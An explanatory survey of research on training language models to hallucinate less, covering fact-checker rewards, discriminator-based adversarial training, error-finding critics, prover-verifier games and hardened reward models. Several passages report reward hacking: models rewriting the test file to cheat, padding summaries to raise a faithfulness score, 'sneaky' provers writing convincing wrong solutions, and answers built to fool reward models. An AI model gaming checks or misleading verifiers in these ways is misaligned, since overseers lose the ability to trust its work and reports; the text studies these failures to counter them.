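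Binary RAR gives no partial credit, so an answer with 18 of 20 claims correct scores the same as one with only two correct. This is a problem because GRPO learns only from differences in reward among a group of answers to the same question. If each claim independently has a 70% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of eight 20-claim answers is free of errors is about 0.6%. The model can learn from such a question only if it sometimes gives a shorter or more cautious answer.

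### Keeping to a supplied document

When the prompt contains a document, the checker can compare the answer with that document instead of searching the web. *EvidenceRL* argues that most training still rewards a correct outcome, so a model can be right even when the evidence doesn't support its reasoning. It aims to make each claim consistent with the supplied evidence.

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *HARPO*, also wanted to preserve creative writing, which benefits from invention. They first trained a 4B reward model to mark unsupported passages and to judge writing quality. The reward for faithfulness is 1 if it marks nothing. Otherwise the reward is negative:

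faithfulness reward = −(length of the marked text ÷ length of the answer)

The answer can earn a further reward for its writing only if the reward model marks no errors. If the model marks even one invented sentence in a summary, the summary gets no reward for style, however well written it is.

A 200-word summary with 20 unsupported words gets a reward of −0.10, and padding it to 250 words raises the reward to −0.08. This difference is small compared with the reward of 1 for a clean summary, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of rewards in the group. If the group consists of just these two summaries, the shorter one gets an advantage of −1 and the padded one gets +1. Padding could therefore be strongly reinforced whenever the model fails to write a clean summary.

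HARPO also shifts the mix of training prompts from 95% creative writing at the start to 5% at the end, with document-based tasks making up the rest. Yu, Jiang and colleagues compared HARPO with other ways of training Qwen3-4B, running each experiment once.

| Training | Summaries with hallucinations | Document questions with hallucinations | Creative writing | General requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
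| None | 7.3% | 3.3% | 17.0% | 11.2% |
| Faithfulness only | 0.7% | 1.0% | 9.7% | 5.3% |
| Writing only | 24.3% | 2.7% | 43.4% | 11.5% |
| Average of both rewards | 3.7% | 0.9% | 28.8% | 5.6% |
| HARPO | 1.1% | 1.0% | 27.5% | 12.4% |

Training on faithfulness alone nearly halved the creative writing score, and training on writing alone more than tripled the rate of hallucinated summaries. HARPO outperformed the starting model on every measure, and did the same for the four other Qwen models in the study. Its clearest gains over averaging the rewards were in summaries and general requests.

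The order of the prompts seems to explain much of this, as the model evidently drifts towards whatever it was trained on last. With the same prompts in a constant mixture, HARPO's hallucination rate on summaries was 4.1%, no better than with averaged rewards. When training moved from document-based tasks to creative writing, the rate rose to 9.6%, above the starting model's 7.3%, and the creative score rose to 34.3%.

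Summaries grew steadily longer when Yu, Jiang and colleagues rewarded only writing quality, and quickly became shorter when they rewarded only faithfulness. With HARPO, summaries grew longer at first, then their length levelled off as document-based tasks replaced creative ones.

### When the checker is wrong

On human-annotated summaries from RAGTruth, HARPO's reward model missed about 39% of the summaries that contained hallucinations, and about 19% of the summaries it flagged had none. During training, a summary with a hallucination that the model misses can receive the full reward for both faithfulness and writing, while a faithful summary that it flags loses both rewards.

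The same reward model also measured the hallucination rates in the HARPO table. By its count, hallucinated summaries fell from 61 to 9 out of 831. Some of that drop could come from the policy learning to make errors that the reward model fails to detect, a problem that Yu, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge.

Binary RAR misses a different kind of error because it accepts claims that the documents neither support nor contradict. If none of the retrieved pages gives Kalai's birthday, "15 June" earns the full reward. The researchers collected the pages before training by searching with a reference answer, so the pages may not cover other details that the model invents. They also dropped prompts with fewer than three pages, which probably removed many obscure subjects. Still, their final evaluation counted unsupported claims as errors, and the model improved on that stricter measure.

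False alarms can also push a model towards short answers. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 2% of true claims, independently of one another. On average, this lowers the precision of an error-free answer by 0.02, whatever its length. But with an all-or-nothing reward, an error-free answer would pass only 67% of the time if it made 20 claims, compared with 90% if it made five. Accepting unsupported claims reduces these false alarms but also lets some invented claims through.

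The choice of judge also affects what a model learns. In the earlier RLFH experiments, training with Vicuna-7B as the judge gave 69.7% precision but only 4.2 correct claims per answer, while training with Mixtral gave 65.5% and 13.1. GPT-4 gave 63.8% and 5.6, although the researchers used a simpler prompt with it to save money. The judges split answers into claims differently and rated informativeness differently, so a more capable judge did not necessarily produce a more accurate model.

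Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used different language models to check answers in training and evaluation, which reduced the risk of overfitting to one checker. Both checkers still extract claims and search Google for support, so a popular error on the web could mislead both. The researchers did not have people check the answers, because verifying long answers by hand was too expensive.

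## How is a language model fine-tuned against a discriminator?

Unlike a fixed fact-checker, a discriminator keeps training on the model's latest answers, so a trick that fools it once may not keep working. Researchers have used discriminators to make stories more varied, to stop a model from cheating on programming tests, and to teach multiplication from examples of correct answers. But a discriminator learns to tell reference answers from generated ones, which isn't the same as telling true answers from false ones. None of the studies that reported numerical results counted factual hallucinations.

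### The adversarial objective

Given a question and an answer, the discriminator outputs D, its estimate of the probability that the answer came from the reference set. Its training maximises:

average of log D over reference answers + average of log(1 − D) over generated answers

The generator works against the second term by trying to write answers to which the discriminator gives a high D.

The best possible discriminator follows from this objective. Suppose an answer has probability p_ref among the references and p_gen among the generator's answers. It contributes p_ref × log D + p_gen × log(1 − D) to the total. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

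ideal D = p_ref ÷ (p_ref + p_gen)

An answer that is three times as common among the references as in the generator's output therefore scores 0.75. If the two distributions are identical, every answer scores 0.5 and the generator cannot raise its score by changing its answers. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) prove in *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* that the generator does best when the distributions match, assuming an ideal discriminator and a model with unlimited capacity. The generator is thus trained to match the reference answers, including their mistakes.

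### What the score can teach

Suppose the reference answers to many birthday questions give the true date 80% of the time and "I don't know" 20% of the time. The model never abstains, and gives the true date 30% of the time and a false date 70%. The table shows the scores from an ideal discriminator with access to the true dates and from one that can't distinguish between dates.

| Answer | References | Model | Score if it knows the dates | Score if it can't tell dates apart |
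|---|---|---|---|---|
| True date | 80% | 30% | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| False date | 0% | 70% | 0 | 0.44 |
| "I don't know" | 20% | 0% | 1 | 1 |

The discriminator that can tell true dates from false ones works much like an answer key. The true date makes up 80% of the references and 30% of the model's answers, so it scores 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.3), or 0.73. False dates score 0 because no reference contains one. The other discriminator can't tell one date from another. Dates make up 80% of the references and all of the model's answers, so it scores every date 0.8 ÷ 1.8, or 0.44. It gives the model no reason to prefer the true date, but it does favour abstention, which so far appears only in the references.

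That advantage shrinks as the model abstains more. If the model abstained half the time, a retrained discriminator would score "I don't know" 0.29 and dates 0.62. The two scores are equal when the model abstains 20% of the time, as the references do. If it withholds true and false dates in proportion to how often it produces them, 24% of its answers are then true and 56% are false. It avoids 2.3 errors for each correct answer lost, which is no better than withholding answers at random.

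A discriminator could do better by learning which questions the references decline, such as those about obscure people. But those are the questions the references' writers couldn't answer, and as with SFT, they may not be the ones this model can't answer.

### From gradients to rewards

Adversarial training is mathematically simpler for images than for text. A pixel's brightness can change by a tiny amount, so software can calculate how a small change to the generator would alter the picture and therefore the discriminator's score. This calculation doesn't work for sampled words, because a word can't change by a tiny amount. A small change to a language model might raise the probability of "June" from 40% to 41%, but the sampled word is still either "June" or something else.

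The usual solution is to treat the discriminator's score as a reward. Reinforcement learning requires only the scores of complete answers, not how the score would respond to a slightly different word, so methods such as GRPO and PPO can use this score as they would use the output of a reward model.

SeqGAN trained a language model against a discriminator in 2017, using networks much smaller than today's. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Generative Reward Modelling* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains that unfinished sentences have no meaningful score, so at each word SeqGAN completed the sentence several times and averaged the scores of the results. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) reports that adversarial training was popular for images, audio and text from about 2014 to 2020,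 but mostly fell out of favour once large language models arrived.

In an early attempt to revive adversarial training, Zhang and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning with generative adversarial feedback (RLGAF) as a replacement for the human rankings in RLHF. They first trained GPT-2, a small model from OpenAI, on questions about short passages. It learned that answers should be brief, but not which words were correct. They also tried an approximation that lets gradients pass through words. With this approximation, the generator either repeated a single token or ended its answer immediately.

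In a larger test, the researchers fine-tuned two versions of a model with 1.4 billion parameters and had people rate the answers to 30 prompts as good (+1), average (0) or bad (−1). The best RLGAF model gained 5 points in total over its starting model, the best RLHF model gained 1, and all four SFT models lost points. These differences are small for 30 prompts.

The ratings also don't measure factual accuracy, because the instructions allowed a coherent answer to count as good even if it was factually wrong. Zhang and colleagues had argued that RLGAF should lower the risk of hallucination, since the generator never copies expert answers directly. They lacked the hardware to test this and invited others to do so.

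### One model in both roles

Wu, Wang and Yao use the same language model as generator and discriminator in a method called SGALM. As generator, the model takes four real examples from a dataset and produces a new one, with both a question and an answer. As discriminator, it takes an example and outputs "Real" or "Fake". The score is the probability of "Real" divided by the combined probability of the two words. Training alternates between the roles, updating the model for one while holding the other fixed.

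The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with separate training for each dataset.

| Test | Before training | SFT | Best other method | SGALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 68.0% | 68.6% | 69.8% | 72.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 48.0% | 51.4% | 51.7% | 53.0% |
| MBPP (programming) | 72.4% | 71.6% | 73.2% | 75.1% |

The margins of error are 1 to 2 points, so only the lead on GSM8K is reasonably clear. All three tests measure accuracy. ARC-Challenge comes closest to testing factual knowledge, but its questions are multiple choice, so the result can't show whether the model would invent an answer or admit it didn't know.

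The model soon became better at detecting generated examples than at producing convincing ones. At first, it gave both real and generated examples an average score of about 0.99. After one round of training, it scored real examples above 0.9 and generated ones below 0.2. The researchers looked through the examples but couldn't find what distinguished the generated ones. The model recognised real examples equally well when it had not seen them in training, so it had not simply memorised them. To keep the generator learning, the researchers rescaled the scores within each batch so that the most convincing generated examples still earned a positive reward.

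SGALM can also filter artificial training data. Wu, Wang and Yao generated eight times as many maths problems as they needed, kept those with the highest "Real" scores, and used them to train a smaller model. With four artificial problems for every real one, the smaller model scored 59.7% on GSM8K, compared with 57.2% after training on real problems alone. Unfiltered problems from the original model lowered its score to 54.3%. Wu, Wang and Yao credit the discriminator with removing "hallucinatory" samples, but they measured only the smaller model's accuracy, not the number of false statements in the data.

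### Keeping a verifier for correctness

If a discriminator can't be trusted to recognise the truth, a developer can leave that job to a verifier. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, do this with verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning (VARL), which they published in July 2026. Damani and Puri had also worked on RLCR, the method that rewards honest probabilities. The VARL reward is:

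reward = (1 if the verifier accepts the answer, otherwise 0) × D

The discriminator trains only on answers that the verifier has accepted, so it has to learn how the model's correct answers differ from human ones and is not rewarded for detecting obvious failures. On birthday questions, the verifier would reject every false date, and the discriminator would judge only how the model presented the true ones. "I don't know" would earn 0, like the false dates, so VARL would encourage guessing for the same reason as ordinary RLVR, unless the developer changed the verifier.

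Multiplying by a discriminator score that can be negative could make failing on purpose the model's better strategy. In one experiment, a model had to combine several numbers to reach a target and submit its solution together with the test file that checked it, so it could cheat by rewriting the test. Suppose 90% of its accepted answers cheat, compared with 10% of the reference answers. An ideal discriminator's score, D, is then 0.1 for cheating answers and 0.9 for honest ones. If the reward for an accepted answer were the logarithm of D ÷ (1 − D), a common alternative to D, cheating would earn −2.2 and honesty +2.2, for an average of about −1.8. The model could do better by deliberately failing the test, which earns 0. Using D itself avoids this because an accepted answer never earns less than a rejected one.

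In the experiment, 10% of the reference answers cheated. After SFT and ordinary RLVR, the model cheated more than 96% of the time at each of the three KL penalties tried. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty failed because it compares answers token by token, and a cheating answer shares many tokens with an honest one. With VARL, cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell to about 1%, while the share of problems solved without cheating rose from 20% to 60%. An ideal discriminator would have allowed as much cheating as the references contained, so real training doesn't follow the theory exactly. Multiplying the two parts of the reward mattered because, when the researchers added them instead, a cheating answer could still earn a positive reward after the discriminator had recognised it.

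The other two experiments were about style. In bug fixing, VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept its edits about as small as human edits, whereas ordinary RLVR reached similar accuracy by rewriting whole programs. In story writing, a language model preferred VARL's stories to human ones 22% of the time, up from 2%. RLVR did slightly better on that measure, but more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with a tenth of the human ones.

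Damani and colleagues also trained models with the discriminator's score alone. In bug fixing, the model learned to make small edits, but its accuracy did not improve. The size of an edit is visible in every example, but its correctness is not. This is the same difficulty as with the birthdays, observed here in a trained model.

### When one side gets ahead

Adversarial training is unstable. If the discriminator learns too fast, it scores everything the generator writes close to 0, and the small differences between scores are a poor guide to which answer was better. If the generator finds one kind of answer that scores well, it may produce little else, which is called mode collapse. The ideal formula should prevent this, since an answer's score falls as the generator produces it more often. But a real discriminator takes time to adjust, and by then the generator may have moved on to another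 kind of answer that scores well, perhaps one that the discriminator had learned to score low but no longer does.

The appendix to the VARL paper describes several precautions against unstable training. Only the discriminator trains during a 20-step warm-up, so that its first rewards are somewhat informative. After that, half the generated answers it trains on are recent and half are drawn at random from all the answers accepted so far, which helps it still detect tricks from earlier in training. The software also skips the discriminator's update whenever its accuracy on the latest batch is 80% or higher. Damani and colleagues say that these measures reduced the instability but did not eliminate it.

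The stability of training also depends on what the discriminator reads. When it read complete stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the model's stories rose and fell as the model and discriminator adjusted to each other. Training became more stable when a separate language model first reduced each story to a description of its plot, style and tone. For factual answers, a similar step could remove differences in length and formatting, but it wouldn't supply any missing knowledge.

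Wu, Brade and colleagues faced a related problem with a model that plays chords to accompany a live melody, without knowing which notes come next. Reinforcement learning with a reward for harmony taught it to repeat a few safe chords. The researchers added a second reward from a discriminator that compared the model's chord sequences with those in real songs. The discriminator could easily recognise repetition, so repeating chords now lowered the model's total reward.

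They, too, limited the discriminator's progress. For the first 200 steps, it received one update for every five updates to the music model. After that, it trained only when the music model was fooling it, meaning that its recent scores gave generated chords a probability of roughly 63% or more of being real.

In simulations, the discriminator restored variety without harming harmony, and removing it brought the repetition back. Twelve experienced musicians then played with the system and found that it adapted faster and gave them more control than an earlier system trained with reinforcement learning. One complained that the earlier system kept giving "the same two chords". That system also differed in other ways, including its training data, so the simulations are better evidence for the discriminator's effect. The study shows that a discriminator can counter reward hacking when the output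 looks unnatural, but a hallucinated birthday looks natural.

### Learning from reference answers alone

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, October 2026) introduced Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), a more ambitious approach that removes the verifier. The discriminator's score is the only reward for a correctly formatted answer. The discriminator, called a judge in the paper, receives the question and the final answer but not the reasoning, and it can be much larger than the generator.

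The researchers had verifiers for three of their tasks, but with RAL they used them only to measure results. The table compares RAL with SFT on the same reference answers and with ordinary RLVR. Countdown-Code is a version of the number puzzle described above. Its figures are average rewards, with a readable but failed solution counting as 20%.

| Task | SFT | RLVR | RAL, judge as large as the generator | RAL, larger judge |
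|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 0.5% | 93.8% | 86.1% | 94.9% |
| Countdown-Code | 44.9% | 85.8% | 71.8% | 87.8% |
| Working out chemical formulas | 94.5% | 67.9% | 77.3% | 81.6% |

With a large enough judge, RAL matched RLVR on the first two tasks and beat it on the third. The comparison somewhat favors RAL because the researchers trained it for longer than the RLVR models. SFT was by far the best method for chemical formulas, so the reference answers could have been better used for SFT on that task.

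A judge can give useful feedback even when every attempt is wrong. RLVR scores all wrong products 0, while the judges tended to give higher scores to products closer to the right one. Bou and colleagues suggest this may explain why RAL progressed faster on chemical formulas, where the model often failed every attempt at first.

These results seem to contradict those of Damani and colleagues, whose discriminator did little to improve accuracy without a verifier. The amount of training may account for much of the difference. Damani and colleagues made one pass through their data. On Countdown-Code, RAL overtook RLVR only after 4,000 steps, or about 17 passes, and it did so with a 32-billion-parameter judge and a 1.7-billion-parameter generator. The judge also received only the expression from each answer and whether the model had changed the test file, which left out most information unrelated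 to correctness.

Arithmetic is also easier to judge than birthdays because a product follows from the two numbers in the question. A judge can learn partial checks, such as whether the last digit is possible or the size is about right, but nothing in a person's name reveals that "15 June" is wrong. A judge could memorise the dates in the reference answers and use them to check answers to the training questions, but that wouldn't help the generator with people outside the training set. The generator would also have no reason to abstain, since none of the references in these tasks says "I don't know".

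### More plausible inventions

Bou and colleagues also applied RAL to text that no program can check. In one experiment, the model had to write abstracts of research papers. The reference abstracts were all biomedical, but the prompt didn't say so. With a judge that trained alongside it, the model learned to write almost entirely biomedical abstracts on varied subjects. The researchers also tried a fixed judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, and told it that the real abstracts were biomedical. The reward kept rising, but by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters. This is an example of mode collapse under a fixed reward, although the two judges also differed in other ways.

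In another experiment, the model received the title of a grant proposal to the US National Institutes of Health and wrote an abstract for it. The generator had 32 billion parameters and the judge 235 billion. To keep training stable, the researchers showed the judge old abstracts as well as new ones, and calculated rewards with a slowly changing average of the judge's recent versions. Scientists with biomedical training then saw a real abstract next to a generated one and tried to identify the generated one. They chose wrongly 55% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The error rate was 44% for the model before training and between 21% and 37% for three leading commercial models.

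The abstracts became more convincing partly by citing invented evidence. One abstract about kidney injury cites preliminary mouse studies in which the applicants' treatment worked better than the most advanced drug in development. The model had been given only a title, so it had no results to report. Bou and colleagues describe such findings as "purported" and count them among the features that made the later abstracts more coherent. Real applicants cite preliminary results, so an abstract with invented results looks more like the references than one with none.

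The model was following its prompt, which asked for a plausible abstract. But the same reward would have the same effect on a model meant to report facts. If the reference answers are full of specific details that the judge can't check, the model can earn the most reward by producing similar details. The researchers propose giving real results to both the generator and the judge, so that the judge could detect when an abstract departs from them.

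### A direct claim about hallucination

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a preprint, claims that adversarial training reduces hallucination. It presents CADAGAN, a modified version of Meta's Llama with a discriminator designed to adapt to different subject areas, such as medicine, law and finance. According to its abstract, CADAGAN hallucinates less and is more factually consistent than baseline models, and can correct errors in real time.

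The abstract gives no hallucination rates and doesn't name the tests or the baseline models. It also doesn't explain how the discriminator would recognise a false statement that reads like a true one. Sciety, a website that gathers public reviews of preprints, lists no reviews of this preprint. The claim is therefore much less well supported than the measured results for TruthRL or Binary RAR, which other researchers can check and, in TruthRL's case, have tried to reproduce.

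## Can a second model trained to find errors reduce them?

A discriminator that compares answers with references rewards answers for resembling the references, so it can reward a false birthday that looks much like the true one. Some researchers have instead trained the second model to find errors. In the most direct test, on short biographies, this cut the number of wrong facts by about three quarters without reducing the number of correct ones. The second model picked out doubtful facts, but a check against Wikipedia determined whether they were wrong. Most other experiments of this kind measured accuracy in maths, which is a poor guide to how often a model states false facts.

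### Resemblance and error

A model trained to find errors learns from answers labelled right or wrong. Unlike a discriminator trained on references, it should ignore differences in style and penalise a mistake even if many references contain it, provided the labels are correct.

A model rewarded for every objection would object to everything, so researchers use an answer key, a document or another checker to label which objections are justified.

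### Judging a solution slice by slice

*Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) combined both aims to improve mathematical reasoning. Its method, GAR, trains a reasoner to solve problems alongside a discriminator that judges the reasoner's working. In one version, the reasoner has 7 billion parameters and the discriminator 1.5 billion. In the other, both start as the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. All of these are distilled models, trained earlier on solutions by DeepSeek-R1.

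A solution can run to thousands of tokens, and the researchers found that judging it as a whole was often unreliable. Their software therefore cuts it at line breaks and at words such as "Wait" and "Therefore", then joins neighbouring pieces until a new line of thought begins or the slice reaches 320 tokens. For each slice, the discriminator writes a brief analysis, a verdict of yes or no, and the start of an explanation. The reasoner's reward is:

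reward = 1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0 + share of slices judged sound

A correct answer with eight of ten slices judged sound earns 1.8, and a wrong answer with six of ten earns 0.6. Even if every answer to a problem is wrong, the rewards can still differ, which gives GRPO a training signal.

In one published example, the reasoner generated the false claim that every positive multiple of 4 is the difference of two positive squares. The discriminator correctly rejected it, since 4 is an exception. But its explanation wrongly extended the exception to numbers that are four times the square of a prime, such as 36, which is 10² − 8².

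Liu and colleagues first had OpenAI's o4-mini label slices of DeepSeek-R1's solutions as sound or unsound, then fine-tuned the discriminator on equal numbers of each. During joint training, the discriminator earns one reward for distinguishing reference slices from the reasoner's, and another, with half the weight, when its judgments match whether the final answer is correct.

Agreement with the outcome is a rough guide to which slices are sound. Suppose nine slices are sound and an error in the tenth makes the answer wrong. A discriminator that rejects only the tenth slice agrees with the outcome on one slice in ten, while one that rejects every slice agrees on all ten. The opposite problem arises when an invented fact, such as the birthday of 20 August, leads to a correct answer, because the discriminator then earns the agreement reward by approving the invention.

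On AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, GAR raised the 7B Qwen model's accuracy from 54.0% to 61.3% and the Llama model's from 43.7% to 53.7%. The lower figures are for the models before any of this training. Liu and colleagues also tested simpler versions of the method on the Qwen model.

| Reward for the reasoner | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.0% | 38.0% |
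| Correct answers only | 56.3% | 40.7% |
| Answers and an ordinary fixed judge | 56.7% | 40.4% |
| Answers and a fixed GAR discriminator | 58.6% | 42.0% |
| Answers and a discriminator trained on agreement | 59.4% | 42.8% |
| Answers and a discriminator trained on resemblance | 60.2% | 43.3% |
| Answers and a discriminator trained on both | 61.3% | 44.3% |

GAR scores 5.0 points higher than ordinary reinforcement learning on AIME 2024, which is one and a half problems. Adding a fixed discriminator accounts for 2.3 of those points, and continuing to train it accounts for the other 2.7. Resemblance alone helped slightly more than agreement alone, perhaps because the reference solutions were mostly sound.

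Accuracy also depends on slice length. It was about 61% with slices of 320 to 560 tokens, but 57.4% with 160 and 56.5% with 1,120, close to what the model achieved without a discriminator. Liu and colleagues explain that very short slices often contain no clear error and very long ones usually contain at least one, so most verdicts at either length are the same and the discriminator learns little.

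The paper also claims better calibration, but its evidence is entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. Average entropy hardly changed, from 5.27% before training to 5.20% after, and it varied less among wrong answers. This shows that the model had not become indiscriminately certain, but it doesn't show that the model's confidence matched how often it was right.

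Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, train a generator to write faulty reasoning steps that deceive a reward model, while the reward model learns to detect them. Averaged over several maths tests, a solver was 3.4 points more accurate when guided by this reward model than when guided by the strongest comparable one. On unfamiliar kinds of problem, the difference was 5.3 points.

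### Why maths gains may not carry over to facts

A judge can check multiplication and most algebra from the text alone, but not someone's birthday. A model can therefore make fewer mistakes in its working and still invent as many dates as before.

Both models that GAR improved did badly on hallucination tests in *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025), another version of Li and Ng's paper. Liu and colleagues tested GAR on maths and programming, so whether it reduced the models' hallucinations is unknown.

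### Looking for the most doubtful fact

*RLAC* (2025) applies the same idea to factual errors. One model writes a biography, and a second, the critic, picks out a claim in it that is probably wrong. A validator checks that claim against Wikipedia. If the claim is wrong, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the writer gets 0, and if it is right, the rewards are reversed.

The reasoning is that a biography is free of errors only if its most doubtful claim is true. Suppose two of its 20 claims are false. Checking one claim at random would find an error 10% of the time, whereas a perfect critic would find one every time. In practice, the critic makes four suggestions for each biography, and DPO trains both models on the results.

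The researchers trained on 120 people and tested on 50 others. The table shows the average number of facts in eight-sentence biographies written by Qwen3-8B. ArmoRM is a reward model that scores the whole answer without checking it.

| Training | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% |
| ArmoRM | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% |
| Checking every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% |
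| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% |

RLAC did about as well as the method by Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, which checks every fact, but used less than a fifth as many checks. The small difference in precision between the two matters less than the size of both gains, especially with only 50 test subjects.

When the researchers replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones in an experiment on Qwen3-4B, the model ended up with 12.8 wrong facts per biography, slightly more than the 12.1 it had before training. Training against an opponent therefore did not reduce errors without a source of truth.

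When the researchers kept the validator but stopped training the critic, wrong facts fell to 3.8 and correct ones fell from 19.6 to 17.8. When the critic kept learning, wrong facts fell to 4.8 and correct ones rose to 21.6. The researchers call the first result superficial because the writing model said less, although a reader who mainly wants to avoid errors might prefer it. The writing model had also learned to avoid the kinds of error that the fixed critic looked for, so by the end about 81% of the facts that critic picked out as errors were correct, compared with about 60% for the trained critic.

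The same kind of Wikipedia check produced the training verdicts and the test scores, so any gaps in it would affect both. The subjects also came from a set of Wikipedia biographies, so the validator could consult pages that may not exist for more obscure people.

### Helpful and misleading solutions

Earlier work aimed to make errors easier to spot. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) noticed that a model trained only for correct answers to school maths problems wrote solutions that people struggled to follow (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*). Contractors given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

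The researchers therefore trained one model, the prover, to play two roles. In the helpful role it writes correct solutions that convince a smaller verifier, and in the "sneaky" role it writes convincing wrong ones. The verifier then trains on both kinds, with the known answers as labels, before the next round.

Any solution that the verifier scores below average gets a reward of −1. When a solution scores above average, a helpful prover's reward is the amount above the average if the answer is right, and minus that amount if it is wrong. For a sneaky prover, these signs are reversed. Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. Contractors could judge the final helpful prover's solutions about as well as the starting model's, and more of the final solutions were correct.

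The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. The researchers call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid it by having one model solve the problem and a second rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to check. On a similar set of problems, the solver alone got 57.0% right and the pair got 56.9%, while their version of the original game got only 22.3%.

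The rewriting model kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it preserved the wrong answers too. A reader or a verifier would have to catch them for the rewriting to help, and Kim and Lee did not test their solutions on people. Both studies also needed problems with known answers.

### Reward models that are harder to fool

The same approach can strengthen the reward model used in RLHF. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), Bukharin, Qian and colleagues trained a model to write answers that one reward model scores highly and another scores poorly. It fooled three leading reward models more than 80% of the time, sometimes with answers that had no punctuation or had random text in the middle.

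The researchers then added about 1,000 of these answers to the reward model's training data as examples to reject. After two rounds, the attack stopped working. RLHF with the improved reward model could run for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) similarly found that policies trained with reward models hardened against attacks drifted less from the starting model, and that an automatic judge preferred their answers.

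Neither result measures the number of false statements. The search method can also miss factual errors because it looks for answers on which two reward models disagree. If both models give a high score to a fluent biography with the wrong birthday, the biography does not meet that criterion.

### Trick questions

Researchers can also train the model on adversarial questions. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the hypothetical example of asking for a summary of a fictional bank's annual report. Before training, the model invents a summary, and afterwards it replies that the bank doesn't exist.

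The closest thing to a measured test of this approach is Song, Shi and Zhao's set of altered maths problems, which taught most of their models to refuse unanswerable questions. One problem gives the ideal speaking rate as 150 words per minute and asks how many words Julie's speech should have, without saying how long she will speak. The researchers fixed the questions before training began, so no second model was looking for new weaknesses. Such a model would need a way to confirm that its questions had no answer. Otherwise, it could teach the first model to deny, for example, that real banks exist.

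### When both models make the same mistake

The main objection to all these methods is that the second model may have learned the same falsehood as the first. If a generator and its critic both wrongly associate Kalai with 15 June, the critic is unlikely to flag the date. GAR and RLAC are both vulnerable because each pairs closely related models.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) measured the effect with questions about medical images. Six models judged wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had written them. After allowing for how lenient each judge was and how plausible each model's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the judge had written it. At those odds, a judge that accepts 30% of other models' wrong answers would accept 50% to 79% of its own.

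Some errors are hard for any model to catch. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tests how well models check difficult maths. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at finding errors in its own solutions, but GPT-5 was also worse at detecting Gemini's errors than its own, so weaknesses shared by the solver and the checker can't be the whole explanation.

One option is to use a critic built on a different base model. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studied errors that a model repeats every time it answers a question, and found that a verifier from another series detected the errors of Qwen2.5-7B better than a Qwen model of the same size. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agree more on wrong answers when they share a developer or a base architecture, but also when they are more accurate. Using a more accurate critic could therefore undo some of the benefit of using a different base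 model.

Newer evidence is less encouraging. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had language models judge which of two answers was better, and found that judges from different companies made the same errors about as often as judges from one company. Shared errors make it less useful to combine judges' votes. If two judges each miss 20% of false claims independently, both miss only 4%, but if they always miss the same ones, the second judge catches nothing the first one missed. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of grading model.

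Retrieved evidence is a stronger reply because it doesn't depend on what either model learned in pretraining. RLAC's experiment with random verdicts shows how much depends on this evidence. Fixed checkers with retrieval also work, and with the all-or-nothing reward of Chen, Asai and colleagues, Qwen3-4B's wrong answers to short questions fell from 68.7% to 41.9%. But RLAC retrieves evidence only for the facts that the critic selects, so a false date that the critic never selects goes unchecked. The critic can still pick out doubtful dates without knowing the right ones, because it can learn from the validator's verdicts that exact dates in biographies of obscure people are often wrong.

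Human labels are also independent of the models, at least when labelers can look up the answer. But they are expensive, and answers that fool the verifier can also fool people. In a pilot study by Kirchner and colleagues, contractors judged fewer of the sneaky prover's solutions correctly in later rounds, even though the prover had trained only against a small model. The researchers warn that the pilot had design flaws.

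## Do models in public use hallucinate less than before?

Recent OpenAI models make fewer factual errors than their predecessors, both in the company's own tests and in an independent one. But an October 2026 update to the free version of ChatGPT raised its error rates, and some of the most accurate models still usually guess when they don't know the answer. Developers also change so much between models that it's impossible to tell from their published figures how much reinforcement learning contributed.

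### OpenAI's own figures

In OpenAI's September 2025 comparison on SimpleQA, the error rate fell from 75% with o4-mini to 26% with gpt-5-thinking-mini, which abstained far more often. Earlier that year, however, o3 hallucinated more than the older o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures.

OpenAI also counts errors in longer answers. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that 9.6% of the model's claims were incorrect, compared with 12.9% for GPT-4o, according to Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025). GPT-5 gave 44% fewer responses with at least one major factual error.

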